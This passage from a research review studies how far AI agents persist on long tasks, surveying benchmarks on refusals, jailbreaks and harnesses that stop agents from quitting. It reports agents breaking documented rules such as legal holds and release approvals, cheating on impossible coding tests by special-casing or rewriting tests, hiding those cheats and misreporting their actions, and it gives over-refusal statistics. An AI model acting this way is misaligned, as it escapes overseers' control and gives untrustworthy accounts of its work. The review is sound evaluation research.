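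Making agents refuse less often would fix some failures and cause others. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other. Across 17 models, agents averaged 80.6% correct on the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% on those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Skill at the tasks did not bring better judgement about when to stop, since a model that solved one version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to solve the other.

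### How well agents work when they comply

The chain calculation assumes that an agent that stops refusing works as well as before. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of this in agents. It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, each of which requires two to eight simulated tools. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees but does the work badly gets a low score. A language model also checks every message for refusals, because some come only after several tool calls.

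Many models of the time complied with harmful requests even without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the requests and Mistral Large 2 only 1.1%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused and 89.9% on the harmless versions.

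Compliant agents thus kept nearly all their competence, at least on short tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and the tools as proxies, so the result is weak evidence about work that takes hours. They also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes carried out the steps without refusing, but wrote a message discouraging self-harm where the task called for one encouraging it. In a long task, a substitution like that could spoil the result, just as a refusal could.

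Later studies suggest that acting through tools itself weakens refusal. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the AgentHarm requests both as conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the models declined it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a smaller change for models that process images. With tools, they failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often on average, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Neither study measures how well the models do the work once they comply.

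Other studies have found that models made to comply against their training can do poorer work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured losses in usefulness of up to 91% with some jailbreaks. One method caused no loss, so compliance alone does not explain the losses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, and about 2% with the strongest jailbreak. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall.

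Small losses on single questions may add up over the many steps of a longer task. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 40% from a subset of the jailbreaks. They used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6, which lacks the usual training to refuse, so most of the loss probably came from the burden of the jailbreak prompts rather than from reluctance. A model that complies without such prompts might lose much less.

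The chain calculation is sensitive to small losses of quality. If removing refusals raised the error rate from 3% to 6% per step, the agent would complete 29% of its 20-step tasks instead of 54%. At an error rate of about 8%, the gain from removing refusals would disappear. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe, and their results for Opus 4.6 support that advice. However, the agentic result does not establish how large the losses are on long tasks.

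### Counting refusals in capability tests

Developers test versions of their models with refusals removed. Evaluators with access only to the public version must decide how to treat refused runs, and their choices differ. METR corrects refusals as it does other spurious failures. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated break-ins, reruns refused attempts and does not count them against the model's skill. This made little difference, because models refused only 6 of 648 attempts to produce working exploits and none at the earlier stages. Wintermute and colleagues leave refused runs out of the pass rate.

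Other evaluators count refusals as failures. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate the responses of a computer environment, does so on the grounds that a simulator that declines to answer is useless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. Without the refused items, the two models score almost the same, 44.9% and 44.2%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the scores to about 26% and 16%. That gap is a real difference between the two products, but almost none of it comes from a difference in skill.

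Nearly all of those refusals came from Anthropic's safety classifiers, separate programs that block requests related to cyberattacks. Provider filters also caused most of the refusals in the biology benchmark, where GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. Training a model to be more persistent would not remove these blocks, because the filter is separate from the model.

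The Cybench results depend heavily on the counting rule. After the first runs, OpenAI verified the evaluators' account, and Kassianik and colleagues retested its three GPT-5.6 models. The fourth column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Refused runs, of 117 | Success with refusals as failures | Success with refused runs left out | Success after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
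| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% | 72.6% |

Counting refusals as failures hid nearly all of Sol's skill. Kassianik and colleagues likewise call Fable 5's score of 0% a "policy-filter outcome" and not evidence that the model lacks ability. Leaving out refused runs seems to overstate skill instead, since Sol's 100% rests on only 11 runs, which may have been on easier exercises. Scores from before and after verification are not cleanly comparable either, because the dates and perhaps the provider's systems also changed. All three models scored about 13 points lower on the defensive questions after verification, so their later Cybench scores may understate their skill.

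Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Kassianik and colleagues searched responses for apologies, statements of inability and references to policy. An honest "I'm unable to find the answer" at the end of a failed run could therefore count as a refusal, and leaving such runs out would inflate the score. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, does not count messages that blame missing information or technical trouble as refusals, so a mistaken claim of inability would look like an ordinary failure. A refusal message also does not prove that the agent held back. In 115 of Liu and colleagues' runs, 2.6% of those in which the agent should have declined, it took the action and then claimed that it had not.

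## What happens when agents are made to keep going

Counts of early stops and refusals show how much work agents leave undone, but not how much of it they would finish if they kept going. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by forcing agents to continue, and results have ranged from a lower score to a tripled one. The results vary partly because researchers use "persistence" to mean several different changes.

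### Five kinds of persistence

A developer can make an agent more persistent in at least five ways, and each helps with a different failure.

| Kind | What the developer changes | Which agent it can help |
|---|---|---|
| More time | The run has a larger budget | One still making progress when the budget runs out |
| More attempts | The agent retries a failed step or starts the task again | One whose results vary from run to run |
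| More checking | The agent tests its work before submitting | One that wrongly believes it has finished |
| Blocked exit | The harness refuses to end the run, or sends the agent back to work | One that gives up |
| Progress tracking | The harness or the agent's notes record what is done and what remains | One that repeats or forgets its work |

An agent prompted to keep going may still not do these things, because the model may not follow the prompt.

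Experimenters often make several of these changes together. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether persistent agents break rules, keeps the completion instructions in its harness's standard prompt, adds a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops too soon. Each message that sends the agent back opens with a notice that the message comes from the harness, not the user. Without the notice, the agent could think the user was insisting or had granted permission, and the experiment would then change what the agent believes as well as how long it works.

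OpenAI claims in its prompting guidance that a few reminders, including one to persist, raised an internal coding score by close to 20%. Because that figure covers all the reminders together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reminder to persist.

### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes an early test in which agents cannot choose to stop. It asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each agent had to write a program that reran the experiments, and a language model graded the work against a detailed list of requirements. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent met, so partial work earns credit.

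In the basic harness, agents had up to 12 hours and could end the run whenever they chose. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. The researchers then built a second harness, which gave the model no way to end the run and prompted it to work piece by piece, and tried three models in it.

| Model | Free to stop | Unable to stop, with new prompts | Change, in percentage points |
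|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | -4.9 |

The weaker of the two OpenAI models more than tripled its score, while the stronger one gained more points. The simple model of quitting described earlier predicts this pattern at low levels of skill, though two AI models are too few to confirm it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom stopped early, so blocking the exit could do little to raise its score, and the drop probably came from the new prompts. Starace and colleagues suspected that the prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the exit from the basic harness and changed nothing else, but they did not run that test. If the new prompts could lower Claude's score by about five points, they could also account for part of o1's 11-point gain, so the experiment does not show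 how much of that gain came from blocking the exit.

Extending the time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised o1's score by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%. On the four papers where the researchers tracked progress over time, its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. If the other papers followed the same pattern, o1 made most of its 11-point gain within an hour, either because it normally quit even sooner or because the new prompts helped it use that hour better.

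Human researchers who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning started more slowly than o1 but overtook it after about 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it. Preventing o1 from stopping kept it working for another 35 hours, but it made little progress in that time.

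### PushBench

A failure to replicate a research paper may reflect a lack of skill. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, therefore designed a benchmark, PushBench, from items that are easy to produce one at a time. The agent has to produce a target number N of them. A program called the verifier checks each submission, and the agent has finished when

number of distinct items that the verifier accepts ≥ N

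Suppose the target is 100 and an agent submits 120 items, of which 40 repeat earlier ones and 10 are invalid, so only 70 count. If the agent then pauses to ask the user a question, PushBench counts the pause as an early stop.

In one set of 36 tasks, the agent looks for files or passages that fit a description in three public Python projects, with targets from 10 to 100. A second set has 24 backlogs of small work units, such as repairing a file's metadata or checking the columns of a table, with targets from 3 to 20. Every task has a step limit, such as 180 steps for a target of 100.

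The researchers compared three controllers. A controller is the part of the harness that carries out or rejects the agent's actions. The standard controller does whatever the agent requests, including ending the run. The gated controller prevents the agent from ending the run until the verifier's count reaches the target. The state-tracking controller does the same and also records which items the agent has submitted and which search pages it has seen. It discards duplicate items, and if the agent repeats a search, it moves on to the next unseen page.

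The table gives results on the 36 retrieval tasks for agents built with LangGraph, a framework for agent software. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Stopped early, standard | Ran out of steps, standard | Succeeded, standard | Succeeded, gated | Succeeded, state-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 33 | 3 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 22 | 11 | 14 | 26 |
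| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 28 |

GPT-4.1-mini never stopped early, so a gate had nothing to prevent. It used its steps to resubmit items, and about nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates. GPT-5.4 stopped early on 21 tasks, but forcing it to continue produced only two more successes. In the researchers' own simpler agent loop, the gate added six successes for GPT-5.4 and one or two for the other models. State tracking reached 69% to 78% in all six combinations of model and loop.

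In the simple model, a gate reduces the quitting rate q to zero but does not change the solving rate s. An agent that keeps submitting the same items has an s close to zero, however long it runs.

No model completed any of the 24 backlogs of work units with the standard or gated controller. In the simpler loop, GPT-5.4 stopped early on 11 backlogs under the standard controller. With the gate, it ran out of steps on all 24 and had no units accepted. A controller that tracked pending, attempted and completed units raised success to 50% for GPT-4.1-mini, 29% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for GPT-5.4.

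### How much of the gain belongs to the agent

These results may overstate what the models could do by themselves, because the tracking controllers do part of the work. When Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the retrieval controller separately with GPT-4.1, filtering out duplicates did no better than the gate alone, at about 39%. Remembering search pages reached 44%, with or without the filter. The full controller reached 72% by also submitting documents that the agent had already seen in its searches. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse than GPT-4.1 without the full controller but exactly as well with it, apparently because the controller had taken over most of the work in which the two models differed.

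Tests of memory software are better evidence of skill that the models already had. Letta/MemGPT lets an agent store notes and look them up later, and the researchers ran it with the standard controller, which allowed the agent to stop. With it, GPT-5.4 completed 26 of the 36 retrieval tasks, about as many as with the state-tracking controller, and 11 of the 24 backlogs, nearly twice as many as with that controller. GPT-4.1-mini gained much less from memory and completed none of the retrieval tasks. The stronger model could evidently use a record of its own progress once it had one.

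All 13 of GPT-5.4's failures on the backlogs with Letta/MemGPT were early stops. Blocking the agent's exit would be most likely to help here, since the agent knew what work remained and had steps left to do it. Cai and colleagues tested memory only with the standard controller, so the size of any gain is unknown.

The type of work also mattered. The tracking controller completed all 18 runs on backlogs made up only of artifact-validation units, but none of the 12 runs on consistency checks. The standard and gated controllers completed no runs of either type. Once the harness kept agents working on unfinished units, the results depended largely on whether they could do those units.

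Commercial agents have better harnesses than the plain loops in these experiments, but they also struggled with large targets. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4 each found 50 items on seven of nine tasks and 100 items on three of nine. They were prompted to continue until the verifier showed that they had reached the target. A longer prompt, with a checklist of accepted items, rejected items, searched pages and the number remaining, did not change these counts. The matching counts may mean that the same few tasks were easier for every agent. Nine tasks are also too few to estimate a success rate.

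In a further test on small software repairs, plain agents completed about 40% of the tasks with the tracking controller and none with the standard or gated controller. Aider, an open-source coding agent, completed 92% with either the standard or the tracking controller. Its own harness apparently already did what the controller adds, so the gain from enforced persistence depends on the quality of the harness it replaces.

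The PushBench results come from one run per task and condition. The tracking controllers also need a program that can check each item during the work, and many tasks have no such program.

### Continuing where a run would have ended

Two later benchmarks tested continuation on harder work. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tests agents on exploiting software vulnerabilities. The standard harness ends the run when the model sends a final message or when the text outgrows the model's context window, the amount it can read at once. The paper's harness instead answers every final message with a fixed request for further work, and restarts the model with a summary when the window fills up. The summary covers verified findings, the state of the system and files, the capabilities achieved so far, failed attempts, and the remaining gaps.

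With this harness, DeepSeek and MiMo gained more verified capabilities on average than when they could stop on their own. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring a harmful skill that an ordinary stopping rule hides. The harness blocks the exit, gives the models more room to work and tracks their progress, so the gain is evidence for the combined effect of all three.

*LoopsBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long chains of dependent work. Agents that could end their own runs usually completed only the first few parts of a chain. Restarting them from outside led to fewer early stalls and more partial progress, but the best combination of model and harness still fully solved only 25% of the tasks.

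On the AutoLab tasks described earlier, three of four models improved under a harness that discouraged early submission. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven newer models on all 36 tasks, three times each. The strongest model's average score was 0.237 above the weakest model's, but the gap between their best attempts was only 0.122. Weaker models could therefore reach fairly good solutions, but less reliably. When GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code moved from a shared harness to their developers' own, their results became more consistent while their best scores hardly changed, as one would expect if a harness mainly helps a model reach its existing level more often.

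Keeping a record can also hurt. In the same study, agents sometimes carried a mistaken conclusion forward or became stuck on an early solution. Experience transferred from other tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

### The returns to longer runs

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance, provides the most detailed measurements of how much agents gain from extra hours. It gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The harness prevented agents from stopping early and restarted them after crashes, so the results measure the effect of making agents continue. Agents could submit work repeatedly and receive feedback from a hidden judge.

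The scores run from 0 to 100 and record the best result so far, averaged over all tasks.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model reached between 70% and 76% of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. The team found that a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale, fits the averages closely:

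S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The formula resembles METR's time-horizon curve, but t is the time the agent has worked, not the time a person would need for the task.

Fitting the curve to Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 12 hours gives a ceiling of about 54, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The fitted curve gives 49.8 at 8 hours, which matches the published score. At 72 hours it gives just under 54, only two or three points above the 12-hour score.

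The extrapolation assumes a fixed ceiling, but the ByteDance team warns that the ceiling may move if longer runs make new parts of a task reachable. Longer experiments still showed the same shape. The team ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the curve explained at least 99.3% of the variation in each average.

To explain the shape, the team assumes that a task consists of many small parts and that each completed part helps the agent with the others. If x is the completed share of the attainable score, progress is proportional both to x, which helps, and to 1 - x, which is what remains:

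dx/d(log t) = β × x × (1 - x)

The equation uses the logarithm of time because the team assumes that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. Solving the equation gives the curve above. The equation also implies that progress per hour is β × x × (1 - x)/t, which falls as the hours pass even if x × (1 - x) stays the same.

The fit is weak evidence for this explanation. An average of best-so-far scores can never fall, and a curve with three adjustable values will usually follow such an average well. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The data support diminishing returns much more firmly than they support any particular cause.

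A single run can look very different from the average. A GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, and only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score stood at 52.3 after four hours, then jumped to 59.7 within the next hour, when the agent concentrated on one component of the score and calibrated its model of the source. It finished at 67.0. If the agent had stopped on the plateau, it would have missed the largest jump of the run, which it could not have predicted from an average curve.

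### One long run or several short ones

The ByteDance team tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, comparing one continuous 12-hour run with six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run reached an average of 43.0, while the best of the six fresh attempts reached 36.1. The results would have been equal if the agent's chance of progress were the same in every hour and its earlier work did not help. The agent therefore built on its earlier work, which suggests that a harness should usually keep an agent going instead of restarting it from scratch. However, all these tasks gave feedback during the run, and a fresh start might be more valuable when an agent makes a wrong early assumption and gets no feedback.

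The agent also scored higher when it could read more at once. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points more after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with 200,000, even though it could store files in both cases.

Once agents were blocked from exiting, further prompting added little. The team compared its basic harness with two common ways to sustain long runs. In goal mode, the agent sets a goal for the task and may mark it complete only after validating the result. The Ralph loop repeatedly starts a fresh agent on the same files and tells it to read and update a progress note. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 in the basic harness, 43.1 in goal mode and 43.4 in the loop. GPT-5.4 scored 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6, respectively.

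Two of the 14 tasks account for more than four-fifths of GPT-5.4's gain of nearly six points in goal mode. The average gain on the other 12 was about 1.2 points, and on one of them, a transport game, the score fell from 11.9 to 1.2. With at most three runs per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### When persistence converts skill into results

Making an agent run for an extra hour can achieve close to nothing, even when the agent has plenty left to do. On the curve fitted to Opus 4.8, the score is rising by about 5.8 points an hour after two hours and about 0.25 after twelve. Suppose each point is worth $10 to the user and each hour of running costs $20. The run is then worth continuing only while it gains at least two points an hour. On this curve, the gain falls below that rate just before the four-hour mark.

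That calculation assumes partial credit. Where only a complete result counts, another hour of work can become more valuable toward the end. An agent with 95 of 100 items has earned nothing yet, and preventing it from stopping could turn failure into success if it knows which items it has already submitted. The same holds for the billing agent that stopped with one month still wrong and an unread file in its folder.

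Persistence mostly uses up budget when the agent cannot learn from the extra time. GPT-4.1-mini kept resubmitting items because nothing in its harness stopped it, and o1 stayed on its papers for 36 hours without finding a way to improve its work. The decision to stop was not the main obstacle in either case. Better notes would help GPT-4.1-mini, while o1 needed either more skill or more informative feedback.

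Newer models also gained more from being made to keep working. On 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, the ByteDance team found that the gain over two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Newer models did not consistently submit more often, but more of their submissions improved the result. A persistence experiment on an older model may therefore be a poor guide to how much a current one would gain.

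The most informative design for an evaluator prevents the agent from ending the run, keeps the prompts and tools the same, and saves the agent's work at regular intervals and when it first tries to stop. The score at that first attempt shows what the agent achieves by its own choice, and later scores show what it left undone. If the score stays flat after the attempt, more persistence alone would not help, at least in that harness. If the score keeps rising, a test that let the agent stop has underestimated what the agent can do.

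## When persistence leads to broken rules and cheating

An agent should stop when a task is impossible, for example because two tests require opposite results, or when it can finish only by breaking a rule it has no authority to break. If the billing agent described earlier finds that it can make March match only by editing a ledger that the company has locked for an audit, it should leave March unmatched and report the conflict.

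Tasks like this separate ordinary persistence from relentless goal pursuit, in which an agent keeps going despite evidence that the goal is out of reach and breaks rules that stand in its way. The two look alike on any task the agent can finish within the rules. With the ledger locked, a persistent agent would try its remaining explanations for the March total and then report that none worked, while a relentless one would edit the ledger.

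### More time to break a rule

Persistence can increase rule-breaking even if it leaves an agent's respect for rules unchanged. In the simple model of quitting used earlier, suppose that no honest solution exists. The agent still quits at a rate of q per hour, and it breaks the rule at a constant rate of v per hour. The chance that it breaks the rule within a budget of T hours is

violation = v/(v+q) × (1 - e^(-(v+q)T))

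which is the earlier formula with rule-breaking in place of solving. The table uses invented rates and an eight-hour budget.

| Rate of rule-breaking v, per hour | Violations if the agent quits at 0.5 per hour | Violations if it never quits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% |

For an agent that seldom breaks rules, removing quitting nearly quadruples violations, though the agent is no more willing to break a rule in any given hour. An agent that never breaks rules still commits no violations when it can't quit. An agent in relentless goal pursuit has a q near zero and a high v. A sensible agent's q should also rise during a run as it finds more evidence that the task is impossible. When a study finds that persistent agents break more rules, the cause could therefore be a lower q, a higher v or both.

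### Tasks that require a broken rule

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the South Korean internet company NAVER, measures the effect with three operations tasks that no agent can complete without breaking a documented rule. In the Retention task, the agent must shrink a store of records to fit a size limit, but the only records left to delete are under a legal hold. In Release, it must deploy new software without the required approval. In Sharing, it must send a partner a list that includes customers whom the privacy policy does not clear for sharing. The agent can always stop, report the conflict and leave everything intact.

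The persistence harness added a line to the task telling the agent to see it through. Whenever the agent tried to stop before meeting the goal, the harness prompted it to re-read the request and keep going, up to six times. The researchers ran the agents alone, with and without this harness. They then kept the harness on and added a scripted user who replied each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. This user had four versions: a silent one that sent only a note that there was no response, an assenting one that told the agent to continue, a delegating one that said "I trust you", and a questioning one that asked the agent whether it was confident in what it had just done, and why.

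They tested three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model made 48 runs in each of the six conditions. Programs, rather than a language model, checked the final state of the files and systems for violations. In the table, the columns for single tasks cover only the open-weight models, and all four rows with a user include the persistence harness.

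| Condition | Open-weight models, all tasks | Retention | Release | Sharing | GPT-5.6 Luna, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, standard harness | 38.9% | 18.8% | 66.7% | 31.2% | 0% |
| Alone, persistence harness | 68.8% | 56.2% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 37.5% | 68.8% | 35.4% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user | 48.6% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user | 65.3% | 66.7% | 95.8% | 33.3% | 6.2% |
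| Questioning user | 41.7% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 33.3% | 2.1% |

The persistence harness raised the violation rate in all four models. The standard harness already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so the agents in the first row were also under some pressure to continue.

Extra chances to break the rule could alone explain the increase in violations among the open-weight models. About half of the runs that would otherwise have ended without a violation had one with the harness, which is what six more rounds with an 11% chance in each would produce. Luna's results are harder to explain this way, because it broke the rule in 11 of 16 Retention runs with the harness and in none of 16 without it. If its chance of a violation had been the same in every round, about 15%, it would have had only a 7% chance of completing all 16 standard runs without one. The harness's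 messages may have made Luna more willing to break the rule, as well as keeping it working. They arrived as system messages, which models learn to treat as more authoritative than the user's, so an agent could have interpreted "keep going until you have finished" as permission.

A questioning user brought the violation rate among open-weight models back to about its level without the harness. The questions probably explain only part of the drop, because even the silent user lowered the rate from 68.8% to 47.2%, and the questioning user lowered it by only 5.5 points more. Runs with a user also included a checkpoint that held the agent's first change to a file or database for approval. That pause, or the extra turn in the conversation, may have led the agent to reconsider. The delegating user's words had a clearer effect, raising the rate almost to its level when the agent worked alone.

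Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the questions with an instruction to keep a running note of each decision and what it was based on. With no user present, this lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models they tested. Luna's rate fell to 2.1%, the same as with a questioning user, but gpt-oss-20b's stayed at 54.2% even though it wrote the notes in every run.

The same harness helped on problems that do have solutions. The researchers ran the open-weight models on ten optimisation problems from the benchmark OPT-BENCH, in which an agent can keep improving a valid answer but has no quick way to find the best one. Average solution quality rose from 0.628 to 0.780, and the share of runs that submitted a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%. The agents made 2.5 times as many tool calls. Lee and colleagues credit the gain to more checking rather than better search.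 The figures fit that explanation, because the share of valid submissions rose by 31% in relative terms and average quality by only 24%. If runs without a valid solution scored zero, the average valid solution did not improve.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the repeated prompts, and quality stopped improving by the fourth prompt. A developer could probably cut the limit from six prompts to four without losing quality, though it is unclear how many violations that would prevent. The questioning user did not lower quality on these problems either.

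The violation rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task so that an agent could complete it only by breaking a rule. There were only three tasks, and the open-weight models nearly always broke the rule on one of them. The users were scripted, and only one commercial model was tested. The persistence also came from prompts. Lee and colleagues do not claim that persistence instilled by training has the same effect, and it could be weaker or stronger.

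### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

Researchers can also make a coding task impossible by changing its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradicted the written specification. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. They did this in ways such as rewriting the tests or writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks, which are smaller and involve a single file.

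When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests rose slightly, from 33% to 38%. Honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and explain if it found the tests flawed. The strict prompt also reduced o3's rate, but only to 33%.

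*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The cheats came at a median of the fourth turn, out of up to 30, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the cheat before running any test. The number of consecutive failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. If persistence led to cheating, one would expect the cheats to follow a long run of failures.

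A single author did this exploratory analysis, and the tasks were short, with the contradiction visible in the test file from the start. An agent might behave differently if it found out only after hours of work that its task was impossible. Still, these agents evidently cheated without first exhausting honest approaches.

One sentence telling Sonnet not to write special cases for the tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, and its honest passes on the original tasks did not fall. In the simple model, the sentence lowered v and gave the agent no reason to quit sooner. When Ghosh asked for a final report after the run, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats, but Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 while working. As in the NAVER study, a user who asked would have learned something the agent did not volunteer.

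### A way to quit

Some of this cheating may have occurred because the agents had no acceptable way to stop. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues required agents to use a fixed number of turns. They then let agents that found an error in the task flag it for a person and end the run. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little.

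Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested quitting as a general safety measure. They ran 12 models through 144 simulated scenarios in which a harmless request left out something important, such as which of several people should receive access to a house. A language model simulated the tools, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. One prompt gave the agent the option to quit. A stricter one required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

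Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strict instruction, and its safety score did not improve.

Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because the scenarios were risky by design and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without an option to quit, which left little to lose. GPT-4o's score did fall, from 1.16 to 0.85. On ordinary tasks an agent can almost never rule out every negative consequence, so the strict instruction would probably end many runs that should continue. The rule for when to ask, which weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of an interruption, would stop fewer of them.

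These results show a drawback of the harnesses that improved scores by preventing agents from stopping. If an agent can't stop, it has no safe way to end an impossible task. A harness that must handle both possible and impossible tasks could reject an unsupported claim that the work is finished but accept a reasoned report that the task is impossible or would break a rule.

### When cheating looks like skill

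Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. The model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores the runs with cheating. The table adds a third way of scoring them to the two given earlier, along with confidence intervals.

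| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The interval for the middle estimate is wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time.

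Counting cheats as failures can understate skill, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent passes by any means. In tests of persistence, if an evaluator forces an agent to continue and looks only at the pass rate, a cheat late in the run will look like skill that the extra time revealed. Evaluators therefore need to read the runs that pass after the agent first tried to stop, especially when they cannot be sure the task has an honest solution.

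### The incidents of 2026

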